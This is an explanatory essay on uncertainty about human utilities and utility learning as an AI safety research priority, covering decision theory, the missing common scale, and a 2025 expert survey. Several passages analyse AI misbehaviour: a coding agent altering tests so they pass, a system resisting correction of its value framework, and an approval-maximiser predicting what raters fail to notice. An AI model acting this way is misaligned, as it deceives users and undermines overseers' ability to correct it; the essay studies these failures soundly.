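# Uncertainty about human utilities and utility learning as a priority in AI safety research

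## Utility functions, and what it means to be unsure of one

Utility learning is the attempt to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work out what people want from evidence, such as people's choices or the answers they prefer, instead of taking a finished objective from a programmer. Researchers who work on it often also want the system to keep track of how unsure it still is about what people want, and to let that uncertainty affect what it does. Since about 2015 a number of researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have argued that this work deserves priority. In the version that Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon set out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those are, and its ultimate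 source of information about them is human behaviour. The ideas are older than AI safety. They and most of the vocabulary come from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice.

### Utility and reward

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person would rather have. Outcomes are usually uncertain at the moment of choice, so decision theorists weight each number by its probability and add up. The sum is the expected utility of an act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the basic rule of the theory as choosing the act for which it is highest. In symbols,

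$$EU(x)=\sum_{s}p(s)\,u(x(s)),$$

where $s$ runs over the ways the world might be, $p(s)$ is the probability of each, and $x(s)$ is the outcome that act $x$ produces in that case. Benavoli and colleagues gloss $p$ as the person's beliefs and $u$ as her "taste".

The numbers come from a thought experiment about gambles, which Houlding (2008) describes in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*. The best outcome gets the value 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. (The method assumes that she can always compare the two, which people with incomplete preferences cannot do.) Besides ranking outcomes, these utilities measure how strongly she prefers one to another by the risks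 she would take to get it. But the values 1 and 0 are arbitrary. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes none of her choices. This arbitrariness is harmless as long as there is only one utility function.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward function, which gives one number per state or step. Training pushes the system to accumulate as much reward as possible, usually with a discount on later rewards. The total reward over a run plays the role that the utility of an outcome plays in decision theory. Nobody knows how to write down a reward function for "a good answer to this question", so developers of large language models commonly train one. In the procedure Benavoli and colleagues describe, the language model produces pairs of answers, people pick the one they prefer, and a reward model learns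 to predict their choices. Its predictions then supply the reward for further training. A standard reward model is therefore an estimate of a utility function, but it gives only a single number per answer, with no indication of how far off that number might be.

### Two things to be unsure of

Benavoli and colleagues describe an online shop's AI agent that must decide whether to refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask her to send the product back for inspection. The agent does not know whether the product is broken or whether the customer is telling the truth. This is uncertainty about the world, which $p$ represents. Suppose the agent also does not know how much its employer minds losing ten euros compared with insulting an honest customer. This is uncertainty about $u$, and evidence about the product cannot resolve it. Houlding calls the first unknown the state of nature and the second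 the state of mind. The state of nature determines which outcome an act leads to, while the state of mind determines only how good that outcome is.

Bayesian statistics handles both in the same way. It starts with a prior, the probabilities given to the hypotheses before seeing some piece of evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities afterwards. *Nonparametric Predictive Utility Inference* (Houlding and Coolen, 2009) states that the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose two candidate utility functions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, each have a prior of one half, and the person then does something that is four times as probable under $u_1$ as under $u_2$. The posterior is 0.8 for $u_1$ and 0.2 for $u_2$. Calculating this likelihood requires an assumption about how choices depend on utilities,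 most often the Boltzmann choice model, in which people choose better options more often but not always.

"Utility uncertainty" means keeping a posterior over utility functions, or a plain list of candidates, instead of only the best guess. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that, with a finite number of demonstrations, a single estimate hides both the noise in the data and the remaining doubt about the reward. That doubt matters in practice because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour and still lead to different behaviour in a new environment, as Lazzati and Metelli note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025).

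Noise and doubt have technical names. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that remains however much data one collects. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer one answer to another, a company can learn that figure to any precision it likes, and the next annotator will still be hard to predict. A reward model that puts the chance of a preference at 0.7 might reflect such a split, or it might reflect three data points. The bare number looks the same in both cases. (Whether the 0.7 turns out right 70 per cent of the time, its calibration, is a further matter.)

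### How utilities became unknown quantities

For a long time decision theorists applied all of this only to beliefs, not to tastes. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, complain that the usual theory lets a person revise her probabilities on new information but not her utilities. Their remedy, first published in 1975, was to give the utility function an unknown parameter with a prior over it. The person acts, compares the satisfaction she expected with what she got, and updates the prior. Houlding and Coolen give a toy example in which a buyer's utility is $(1-\theta)$ times the money saved plus $\theta$ times the speed, and she does not yet know $\theta$.

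Houlding argues that people can be unsure of their own preferences. He points out that test drives and free samples would be pointless if buyers already knew how much they liked the product, and he quotes the economist Herbert Simon on an organism that "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". He also cites Erdem and Keane's study of three years of laundry-detergent purchases by American households. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them did only slightly better than one in which they seek immediate satisfaction. Cyert and DeGroot hoped that learning about one's preferences could also explain the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people's answers fit no fixed utility function. Houlding rejects this explanation because it would work only if a person learned about her tastes merely by being offered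 the lotteries.

In adaptive utility, choosers are unsure of their own utilities. An AI system has to deal with uncertainty about somebody else's, and the work closest to its position grew out of medical advice. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, first published in 2000, Chajewska and Koller (2013) argue that an adviser should treat a person's utility for an outcome like any other unknown quantity and put a probability density over its possible values. Their case was prenatal testing, which can detect Down's syndrome but carries a risk of miscarriage, so the right decision depends heavily on how a woman weighs the two. Combining the relevant attributes gives 108 distinct outcomes, or 66 after removing the very unlikely ones, and interviewers covered only about ten an hour, which is too slow to ask each woman about all of them.

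So Chajewska and Koller learned a prior from other patients. Their model divides the population into several types of people. Within each type, utilities follow a bell curve in many dimensions, and each person's stated answers equal her underlying utilities plus random noise. They fitted the model to interviews with 51 women at a clinic in San Francisco, each of whom had rated 22 outcomes by two methods. The best models had three types, and models with several types scored substantially better than models with one. They say the sample was too small to take the fitted structure as the true one. The two interview methods (the gamble described above, and marking a point on a visual scale) also produce such different values that Chajewska and Koller had to treat the answers as two separate databases, so it is unclear what the "underlying" utility is.

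The example also shows that whether uncertainty counts as epistemic can depend on who is deciding. For an official who must write one guideline for everybody, the differences between the 51 women are permanent variation. A doctor with one patient is mostly uncertain because she doesn't know that patient's utilities, and she can reduce this uncertainty by asking. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) criticises the guideline of the time, testing for all women above 35, on this ground.

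### One choice, two utility functions

Suppose a system must choose for someone among three options, and its posterior is the one computed above.

| | Probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| $u_2$ | 0.2 | −20 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean | | 4 | 5.8 | 0 |

Option A is the best choice if $u_1$ is right and a disaster if $u_2$ is. Its expected utility is $0.8\times10-0.2\times20=4$. Option B's is $0.8\times6+0.2\times5=5.8$. Option C, which can be thought of as leaving things alone, gets 0. An expected-utility maximiser therefore picks B, while a system that kept only the most probable utility function would pick A.

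So carrying the whole distribution makes a difference. But look at what the calculation used: one average per option and nothing else. Imagine a second system that has no doubts whatever and is certain that the options are worth 4, 5.8 and 0. It picks B too. This holds in general. Write $P(\theta)$ for the probability that utility function $u_\theta$ is the right one, and $p(o\mid d)$ for the probability that decision $d$ leads to outcome $o$. Then

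$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_o p(o\mid d)\,u_\theta(o)=\sum_o p(o\mid d)\,\bar u(o),\qquad \bar u(o)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,u_\theta(o).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary expected utility with a single known utility function, the mean $\bar u$. Chajewska and colleagues call this well known and use it to find the best plan for a patient by running standard software with each outcome's mean utility. When nothing more can be learned, a system that maximises expected utility behaves exactly as if it were certain of the mean. Uncertainty does not by itself make a machine cautious, though people sometimes expect it to. The only caution in the example comes from including the −20 in the average.

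The derivation assumes that the outcome carries no information about which utility function is right. Houlding gives an example where this fails. One shop sells only chocolate cake. A second sells either carrot or sponge, and its owner is good at guessing which his customers would like that day. Suppose a customer does not know which of those two she would like. The right one is worth 1 to her, the wrong one 0, and chocolate 0.7. Carrot and sponge each have a mean utility of 0.5, so comparing means favours chocolate. Yet if the owner always guesses right, the second shop is worth 1. The correct procedure averages the utility of carrot cake only over the cases in which she would be served it.

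Learning breaks the equivalence more thoroughly. Houlding says that adaptive utility recommends the same choice as the classical theory in a single decision, and that the two differ only when decisions come in sequence. Houlding and Coolen give the example of someone who knows five fruits, with utilities 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and comes across a new one. They assume only that the new fruit's utility is equally likely to fall into each of the six intervals that the known values mark off between 0 and 1, which puts its expected utility between 0.375 and 0.542. Suppose she is a pessimist who goes by the lower figure, and her only familiar option is the 0.4 fruit. If she chooses once, she takes the familiar fruit. If she has three choices, she tries the new one first, because she can have it again if it is good and loses only one turn if it is bad. Some people are still reluctant to try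 new options, and *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) coins the term "trial aversion" for an aversion to options whose resulting utility is highly uncertain.

### The missing common scale

Doubling every number under $u_1$ makes A, B and C worth 20, 12 and 0. This doesn't change the preferences, since a person with these utilities makes the same choices as before, including choices between gambles. But the means become 12, 10.6 and 0, so A has the highest mean.

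Boutilier (2003), who calls this quantity "expected expected utility", pointed out that decisions based on it are sensitive to how each utility function is written down. The problem comes from the scale. Multiplying $u_1$ by anything above 1.5625 flips the decision, whereas adding a constant to $u_1$ raises the mean of every option by the same amount and so changes nothing. The scale expresses how much is at stake if one hypothesis is right compared with the other. In the original numbers, taking A instead of C loses twice as much under $u_2$ as it gains under $u_1$. After the doubling, loss and gain are equal. Watching the person choose among A, B and C will not reveal which scale is correct, because both versions of $u_1$ predict the same choices.

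One proposal is to use shared anchors. If every candidate utility function has the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, we can set their utilities to 1 and 0 in each function. Boutilier showed that this assumption gives a sensible common scale, and Chajewska and colleagues apply it by fixing one best and one worst outcome for their patients. Houlding thinks the assumption is unreasonable for many problems. It fails in the A/B/C example, because A is the best option under $u_1$ and the worst under $u_2$. We could look for anchors outside the available options, such as a catastrophe that is worst under both functions, but we would then have to assume that the catastrophe is equally bad under both, which is the kind of comparison we were missing.

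In Houlding's own construction, the person makes the comparison directly. She considers pairs of an outcome and a state of mind, and uses the best pair (here, A with $u_1$ true) and the worst (A with $u_2$ true) as the ends of the scale. She then uses gambles between these two pairs to place the top and bottom of each utility function on the scale. To arrive at the original table, she would have to be indifferent between C with $u_1$ true and a gamble that gives the best pair with probability two-thirds and the worst pair otherwise. She would also have to be indifferent between B with $u_2$ true and the same kind of gamble with a five-sixths chance of the best pair. This settles the scale, but Houlding concedes that nobody could ever play such gambles, since nobody can choose what her true preferences are, and it is hard to know how far to rely on the answers.

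Moral philosophers face the same difficulty. Someone torn between two moral theories may want to weigh them by probability, but must then compare how much is at stake under each. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill on this "problem of intertheoretic comparisons". One response is variance voting, which rescales each theory until its values have the same variance across the options, and then averages. *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* lists it among the prominent approaches, and the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) covers it in part of a chapter. A cruder, related method rescales each theory's values to run from 0 to 1. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, finds apparently fatal flaws in the existing general schemes and would compare only theories that share enough principles to provide a basis for comparison.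 In the A/B/C example, that might mean deciding that the advantage of B over C is the same good under both hypotheses, and scaling $u_2$ up until the two figures for that advantage agree.

| Common scale | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 4 | 5.8 | 0 | B |
| $u_1$ doubled | 12 | 10.6 | 0 | A |
| Each utility function from 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.16 | A |
| Equal variance, C at 0 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 0 | A |
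| Equal advantage of B over C | 3.2 | 6 | 0 | B |

Both automatic methods choose A because matching the spreads requires shrinking $u_2$ relative to $u_1$, which also shrinks the large loss under $u_2$. Giving each hypothesis equal influence is defensible if one has no idea how the stakes compare. But if $u_2$ was included only because A might be a disaster, equalizing the spreads discards the size of that possible loss.

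The same goes for a program that averages over a posterior of reward functions. Its designers have fixed a common scale somewhere, perhaps in the prior, whether or not they thought of it as a judgement about stakes. A scale that works for familiar outcomes may not extend to new ones. Houlding and Coolen leave open how to set the ends of the interval when an outcome could be far better or far worse than anything the person has experienced.

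## The case for making this a research priority

If developers could simply tell an AI system what to aim for, uncertainty about utilities could stay a specialist topic in decision theory. The argument that AI safety researchers should make it a priority has five premises:

1. Nobody can write out in full what a general-purpose system should aim for.
2. The better a system is at pursuing its objective, the more a mistake in the objective costs.
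3. Systems will therefore learn their objectives from data, and the data will leave several objectives possible.
4. A system that keeps track of this remaining doubt can ask a person, hold back, or hand over the decision.
5. Companies will not produce such systems in time just by improving their products.

The claims about asking and about companies are the most doubtful of the five, but the argument depends on them, because the other three would support many other kinds of safety research equally well.

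### Where the argument came from

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls value learning vital, although it lists it last of six topics. Four of the others concern how a highly capable agent should reason, and the fifth concerns agents that accept correction. The agenda includes value learning because an agent that reasons well and accepts correction may still be pursuing a bad goal. It also calls for the system to notice where its training data give it no information and to question its operators on exactly those points.

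Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) list a much wider range of topics in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, from labour markets to autonomous weapons. The paper grew out of a 2015 conference and was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. In the long-term section, they call for ways to build systems that acquire values while running, and suggest inverse reinforcement learning as one approach. They discuss uncertainty, for instance about the logical consequences of a system's beliefs, but say little about a system being unsure of the values themselves.

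*Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, a 2015 essay by a doctoral student in machine learning, goes further by ranking value learning first among five research directions. It ranks second the statistical problem of recovering values from evidence only loosely connected with them. This essay too treats values as something to estimate, and it does not discuss how uncertainty in the estimate should affect behaviour.

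That last step is mainly associated with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. An essay published by OpenMind, a website of the Spanish bank BBVA, states that it is useful to give systems explicit uncertainty about the true objectives of the people they are meant to help. Russell condensed his approach into three principles, which Benavoli and colleagues also adopt. The machine's goal is to satisfy human preferences, so what it learns about them affects what it does. It starts out uncertain about those preferences, which gives it a reason to look for evidence, and human behaviour supplies that evidence. The objections that are hardest to answer concern the goal of satisfying preferences, although the uncertainty has received most of the attention.

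### Writing the objective down

Russell and colleagues take their simplest example from a textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner has the objective of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, and it can also empty its dirt container. So it repeatedly dumps dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The objective should have been based on how clean the floor is.

This shows that people write bad objectives, but it is weak evidence that they cannot write good ones, since a single sentence fixes the mistake. Tasks with no natural boundary provide better evidence. Russell and colleagues consider a utility function that covers an entire body of law. Even a literal translation of the law would be far beyond anyone's ability, and it would work badly, because legislators assume that the people applying the law will be flexible and already share most of the background values. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a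 system that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Its designers meant it to cure cancer without doing anything bad, but the list of bad things it could do is endless. The 2015 essay compares this with building a bridge. A bridge has a few requirements, chiefly not falling down, and engineers can capture them with properties such as tensile strength. Nobody has a similarly short list for a system that takes on thousands of different tasks.

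One could answer that the list does not need to be complete. Employers give incomplete instructions every day and mostly get what they want. This answer has become much stronger since 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein said that writing out the operators' full intentions in a machine-readable format was implausible even for simple tasks. English is now in effect a machine-readable format, because a developer can write a page of instructions, including "don't do anything the user would object to", and a language model will follow it tolerably well.

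But the phrase "anything the user would object to" does not list the objectionable things. The model fills them in from what it has learned about people, just as a judge fills in the law. The page of English briefly points to an objective that the model got from data, so this reply leaves a modest form of the first premise intact: people can indicate what they want quite well if the system already has a good idea of it.

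### Why a small mistake might matter more later

Russell and colleagues say that as systems become more powerful and autonomous, a failure of this kind could do correspondingly more harm. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate why with a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell had a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by mutation and selection) develop an oscillator. The winning circuit was a makeshift radio rather than a normal oscillator. It used the tracks on the circuit board to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. The designers had not thought to rule this out, and a stronger search finds more solutions that nobody anticipated.

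A little arithmetic makes the point more exact. Suppose that a learned utility function is right about every option except one in a million, which it rates as the best thing available although it would be a disaster. A system draws $n$ options at random and takes the one with the highest rating. The chance that it picks a disaster is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{n}.$$

With a thousand options this is 0.1 per cent, with a million it is 63 per cent, and with five million it is over 99 per cent. The utility function and its average accuracy are the same in all three cases, and only the number of options searched differs.

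One reader of the 2015 essay concluded from this kind of reasoning that a utility function is safe to maximise only if it has no errors anywhere in its domain, because a sufficiently powerful system could eventually seek out even a single error far from the training data. Machine learning usually aims for a low average error, but here it would need a worst-case error of zero and would also have to correct the mistakes in its training data.

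This claim is too strong as stated. If the function confuses the second-worst option with the worst, no harm follows, because the system will choose neither. An error matters only if it ranks a bad option above all others and the system can bring that option about. The system must also be one that chooses the top-rated option, and there are other ways to use an estimated utility. Still, for a system that can bring about many outcomes, never ranking a bad one first is a severe requirement.

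The more serious problem with the second premise is that it assumes the share of misrated options stays fixed as the system improves. A more capable system presumably also learns better. If the share falls to one in a billion by the time the system can search a million options, the chance of disaster is back at 0.1 per cent. So the premise also requires that a system's objectives improve more slowly than its ability to pursue them.

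The 2015 essay argues for that claim. A system with a false belief about the world will make wrong predictions and can notice them, but a system with the wrong values may never get evidence that they are wrong. This difference is smaller than it looks, because developers can test for good behaviour as well as for correct facts. If half of the training examples concern what people prefer, training penalises mistakes about preferences just as it penalises mistakes about facts. However, corrections to the system's values still come from people, so they cover only the cases somebody thought to check, and they are wrong where the people are wrong. This probably makes values harder to get right than physics, though nobody knows how much harder.

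Arguments of this type have steered millions of dollars of philanthropy and many careers. In the Future of Humanity Institute's interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher at the Oxford institute, said they had received too little scrutiny for that level of investment, though he supported the field's continued expansion. The second premise illustrates his concern. A strong optimiser with a slightly wrong objective could clearly do great damage, but whether it will depends on how fast two things improve relative to each other, which the standard examples don't address.

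### Learning objectives from too little evidence

When the 2015 essay appeared, designers wrote the goals of nearly all systems by hand, and the main exception was some early work on inverse reinforcement learning. Reward models have since made learned objectives common, so this part of the third premise has largely come true. *What is ambitious value learning?* explains the hope behind learning objectives. Thinking hard is unlikely to produce a good specification, and even small errors in one can lead to bad results. Perhaps data can do better, since machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space of possibilities. "Ambitious value learning" means using machine learning to learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour, which the AI system then maximises.

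Soares and Fallenstein explain why the data may not be enough. A training set might label many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of needless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits these labels might be that human-shaped things should look happy, and a system that learned this rule could build cheerful puppets. Developers could add examples with puppets, but to know which examples to add, they would have to think of every dimension that matters, which is the same problem that made the objective difficult to write by hand.

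The puppet example now looks a bit dated, because a system that has read much of what people have written is unlikely to think that people value puppets as much as humans. Soares and Fallenstein half expected this. They remark that it takes no deep psychology to work out that people care whether the human-shaped things are human, and care much less whether there is a breeze. General knowledge of this sort settles many of the ambiguities in a training set, so not every logically possible reading of the data is plausible.

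General knowledge does not settle questions when the evidence about them is skewed. The 2015 essay lists several reasons to expect skewed evidence about human values: people are often wrong about what they value, they act immorally, and their values change over time. Suppose raters consistently score one type of answer half a point too high, say because it sounds confident, and their individual ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 10,000 ratings has a standard error of 0.01, so it will be close to the raters' shared opinion but about half a point, or fifty standard errors, above the true score.

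A system that computes its uncertainty from the number of ratings will become almost certain of the wrong objective if it sees enough ratings from biased raters. The data can therefore leave the objective underdetermined in two ways. The system may have seen too little evidence, which a sensible calculation will show. Or it may have seen plenty of misleading evidence, which the calculation won't show unless the designers allowed for biased raters. The argument for representing uncertainty is far stronger in the first case, but the fears behind it are often about the second.

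### What the doubt is good for

Suppose a system can follow its usual plan, which is worth 5, or a new plan that looks better. The new plan is worth 10 if the system has understood what people want, but −1000 if it has misunderstood them, which has probability $p$. The system can also ask someone first and learn for certain whether the new plan is all right.

| | $p=0$ | $p=0.001$ | $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
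| New plan | 10 | 8.99 | −0.1 |
| Usual plan | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask, then choose | 10 | 9.995 | 9.95 |
| What asking is worth | 0 | 1.005 | 4.95 |

The bottom row is the value of information, the gain in expected utility from learning something before deciding. A system with no uncertainty gains nothing by asking, however easy it is to ask. At one chance in a thousand, the system would go ahead with the new plan if there were nobody to ask, but it would give up a full point of utility to be able to ask. At one in a hundred, it drops the new plan unless it can check. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model of shutdown, applies similar reasoning to letting a person stop the machine.

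This is the best part of the case for utility uncertainty, because the caution follows from maximising expected utility and nobody has to add it by hand. Utility uncertainty is also useful in systems well short of superintelligence. Among their short-term priorities, Russell and colleagues want research on when an automated system should hand over control, and on how to apply human judgement efficiently to the decisions where it is most valuable. A system can do this only if it can estimate where its own judgement is unreliable. The corresponding problem in the 2014 agenda is to find the dimensions on which the training data give no information and to generate questions about them. Later work calls this inductive ambiguity identification.

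The table also shows the limits of the idea. The system holds back only because it has a usual plan worth 5. With neither a tolerable fallback nor anyone to ask, it acts on average utilities, as any expected-utility maximiser does when it has nothing more to learn. A more serious limit is that the system's caution depends on $p$. If the designers never included the hypothesis under which the new plan is a disaster, the system is in the column for $p=0$ and will neither ask nor hesitate. The raters' half-point bias would put it in that column.

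Soares and Fallenstein raised a related objection as early as 2014. A system that is uncertain about moral questions could learn values by watching and interacting with people, but it would learn them within a framework (the list of hypotheses, the prior, and the rule for interpreting what people do). The system would use people's answers to its questions as information, but it would have an incentive to resist changes to the framework, even a flawed one, because such changes would make it worse at its job as the current framework defines it. It might therefore resist correction of errors that its designers didn't foresee, even though it would accept correction of those they did.

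A system with a fixed objective is in the $p=0$ column for everything, so some doubt still seems better than none, and that is a good reason to do the research. But this supports only the claim that representing the gap protects against the parts of it that someone has represented, which is weaker than the fourth premise first appears to be.

### Would companies do it anyway?

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could make progress on now, that few people were working on, that would help with aligned systems in particular and not just intelligent ones, and that would be unsafe to leave to AI systems themselves. They left out program verification, which they consider crucial, because an active research community was already studying it. The 2015 essay likewise says that most of its directions seemed to get too little research relative to their possible value to society.

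Part of value learning can no longer be called a priority on the grounds that few people work on it, because reward models have become a normal part of making commercial language models. Companies did not need a safety argument to adopt them, since a model that answers the way customers like is a better product. A prediction in 2014 that the market would neglect value learning altogether would have been wrong.

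The fifth premise therefore has to be narrowed to a claim about uncertainty. A company has every reason to estimate accurately what users like in the requests it receives thousands of times a day. It has less reason to measure how wrong the estimate might be in rare or unprecedented cases, and a product that keeps stopping to ask questions can be annoying. But an agent that deletes the wrong files also loses customers, and a company that wants to sell such agents will want them to check when necessary. Commercial pressure should work reasonably well where mistakes are frequent, visible and small enough to survive, but badly where they are rare and very large, or where customers never discover them. The early agendas focus mostly on the latter, and the 2015 essay adds that capabilities might change too fast for the usual process of trial and error. All of this is a forecast, though a plausible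 one.

Soares and Fallenstein expect AI systems to take over much scientific labour. They argue that a good automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor. They do not think this works for alignment, because nobody can safely delegate a problem to an agent that has an incentive to deceive them. They do allow that early systems might take over part of the work if people can trust the results well enough. The disagreement is then about whether people can check those results without first solving the problem themselves. This seems harder for work on human values than for most engineering, because there is no equivalent of a failed experiment.

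Russell and colleagues compare safety research with home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely, as long as the probability is not negligible. This justifies a modest investment, which is all they claim. It does not show that utility learning should take priority over other kinds of safety research, because the same argument supports those too.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

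Suppose that all five premises are true. Two objections still go to the heart of the programme, and they pull in different directions.

One objection is that a very capable system will work out our preferences anyway. If a machine can do advanced science, the argument goes, it can surely also understand that people don't want to be test subjects. Russell and colleagues come close to conceding this when they say that methods that require more understanding may become workable as systems become more capable. On this view, there is little reason to spend years teaching machines something they will learn by themselves.

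Soares and Fallenstein argue that a system could understand its designers' intentions perfectly and still have no tendency to carry them out. They compare this to how people learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but did not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

The difference is whether the system's beliefs about people's utilities are part of what it maximises. A system that follows Russell's principles averages over the candidate utility functions, as in the choice among A, B and C, so as it becomes more capable, its beliefs improve and so do its decisions. A system that maximises the number of approving ratings it gets also forms better beliefs about people's utilities as it becomes more capable, but those beliefs are not part of its objective. It treats what people want as a useful fact about its surroundings, which it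 can use to please the raters and also to predict what they will fail to notice.

The objection is therefore right about the psychology, in that researchers do not have to supply a finished theory of human values if the link between beliefs and decisions is in place. A rough start is enough, and the system will fill in the rest. But this is not a reason to neglect the link. The objection also leaves out the period before the system has learned enough, when it is already making decisions, some of them irreversible. Explicit uncertainty is most useful during this period, which could be short if learning is fast.

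How much should one make of contraceptives? The example proves that understanding without obedience is possible. It says less about how likely it is in a machine, since natural selection never examined anybody's opinions and could not retrain people who had the wrong ones, while developers can do both. (Soares and Fallenstein themselves warn against treating natural selection as a person.)

The other objection is more troubling for the programme because it concerns the kind of system that already exists. A language model can usually explain what a vague request is meant to achieve. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent changes the tests instead. When asked afterwards whether the user would have wanted this, the agent answers no. If that answer is sincere, the agent did not lack information about the user's utilities. In terms of the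 table above, $p$ was not interestingly uncertain, since the agent had every reason to be confident that the user would dislike what it did. Asking the user would have told it nothing new, and better utility learning would have made no difference.

The agent may not have "known" what the user wanted when it changed the tests. It may have considered the user's wishes only once somebody brought them up, or it may have said no because models tend to agree with an implied criticism. To help distinguish these possibilities, the user can state in advance that the tests are off limits, which removes any uncertainty. If the agent then stops changing them, the problem was at least partly that it had failed to infer or consider the user's wish. If it changes them just as often, uncertainty was not the cause.

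Supporters of utility learning have a partial answer to the persistent case. The agent presumably learned to change tests because training rewarded it whenever the tests passed. That reward was a bad estimate of what users want. If the training process had tracked the uncertainty in that estimate, it might have flagged the attempts with altered tests for a person to review. On this view, the reward used in training should account for uncertainty about what users want, whether or not the finished system represents that uncertainty itself.

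This is a real use for the research, but it gives up much of what Russell originally proposed. His principles describe a machine whose goal is to satisfy human preferences and which reasons about what they are. Developers cannot write that goal directly into a language model. Training rewards some behaviour and discourages other behaviour, and even a perfectly learned reward would not settle what the resulting system pursues in new situations. From the start, Soares and Fallenstein distinguished finding good goals from getting an agent to reliably pursue whatever goals it is given, and they thought the second challenge offered the most questions to work on. The more often models act against wishes they demonstrably understand, the more effort should shift from learning utilities to that second challenge.

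### How the priority ranks now

By 2021 value learning was no longer a separate item in at least one prominent list of safety problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) named four problems that it described as ready for research: withstanding hazards, identifying hazards, steering systems ("alignment"), and reducing the hazards of deployment. Learning what people want is one of many topics under steering.

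In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) scored research areas by importance and tractability. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate areas from a list of 105, and 53 did so. For each area they rated, respondents stated on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two claims. The importance claim was that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage. The tractability claim was that an extra 10 million dollars over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's score is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating, up to a maximum of 25. The survey team ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both claims.

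No item on the list is about a system's uncertainty over human values. These are the closest ones, with the number of raters in brackets and one of the leading areas for comparison:

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
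| 26 | Robustness to underspecification | 4.17 (6) | 3.67 (6) | 15.28 |
| 35 | Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 14.06 |
| 43 | Better elicitation mechanisms from humans | 3.60 (10) | 3.67 (9) | 13.20 |
| 45 | Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |

"Underspecification" here means keeping agents aligned when their objectives are vague or shifting, and "uncertainty quantification" means measuring uncertainty in a model's predictions in general. By contrast, the top-ranked area was forecasting how new capabilities emerge as models grow, and six of the top ten areas are about better evaluations of what models can do. Respondents evidently preferred practical measurement to theory.

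The exact places deserve little weight. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional, and the places of the areas in the table are even less certain than that suggests. Six people rated underspecification, and they disagreed more than most raters did. The variances in the survey imply a standard error of about 3 points for its score, if the two ratings are independent. Moving the score by one standard error either way could put it anywhere from about 8th place to about 50th. The respondents also chose which fields to rate, and O'Brien and colleagues had found many of them by looking for people who had written well-known work in each field, so most areas were rated by people close to them. A 4 from an expert on elicitation may not mean the same as a 4 from an expert on cyber-attacks, which is again the problem of the missing common scale.

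The question about 10 million dollars in two years also disadvantages long-term theory, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. But that can't fully explain elicitation's middling position. Elicitation scored 3.60 for importance alone, between "neutral" and "agree", and the importance question didn't involve money or time.

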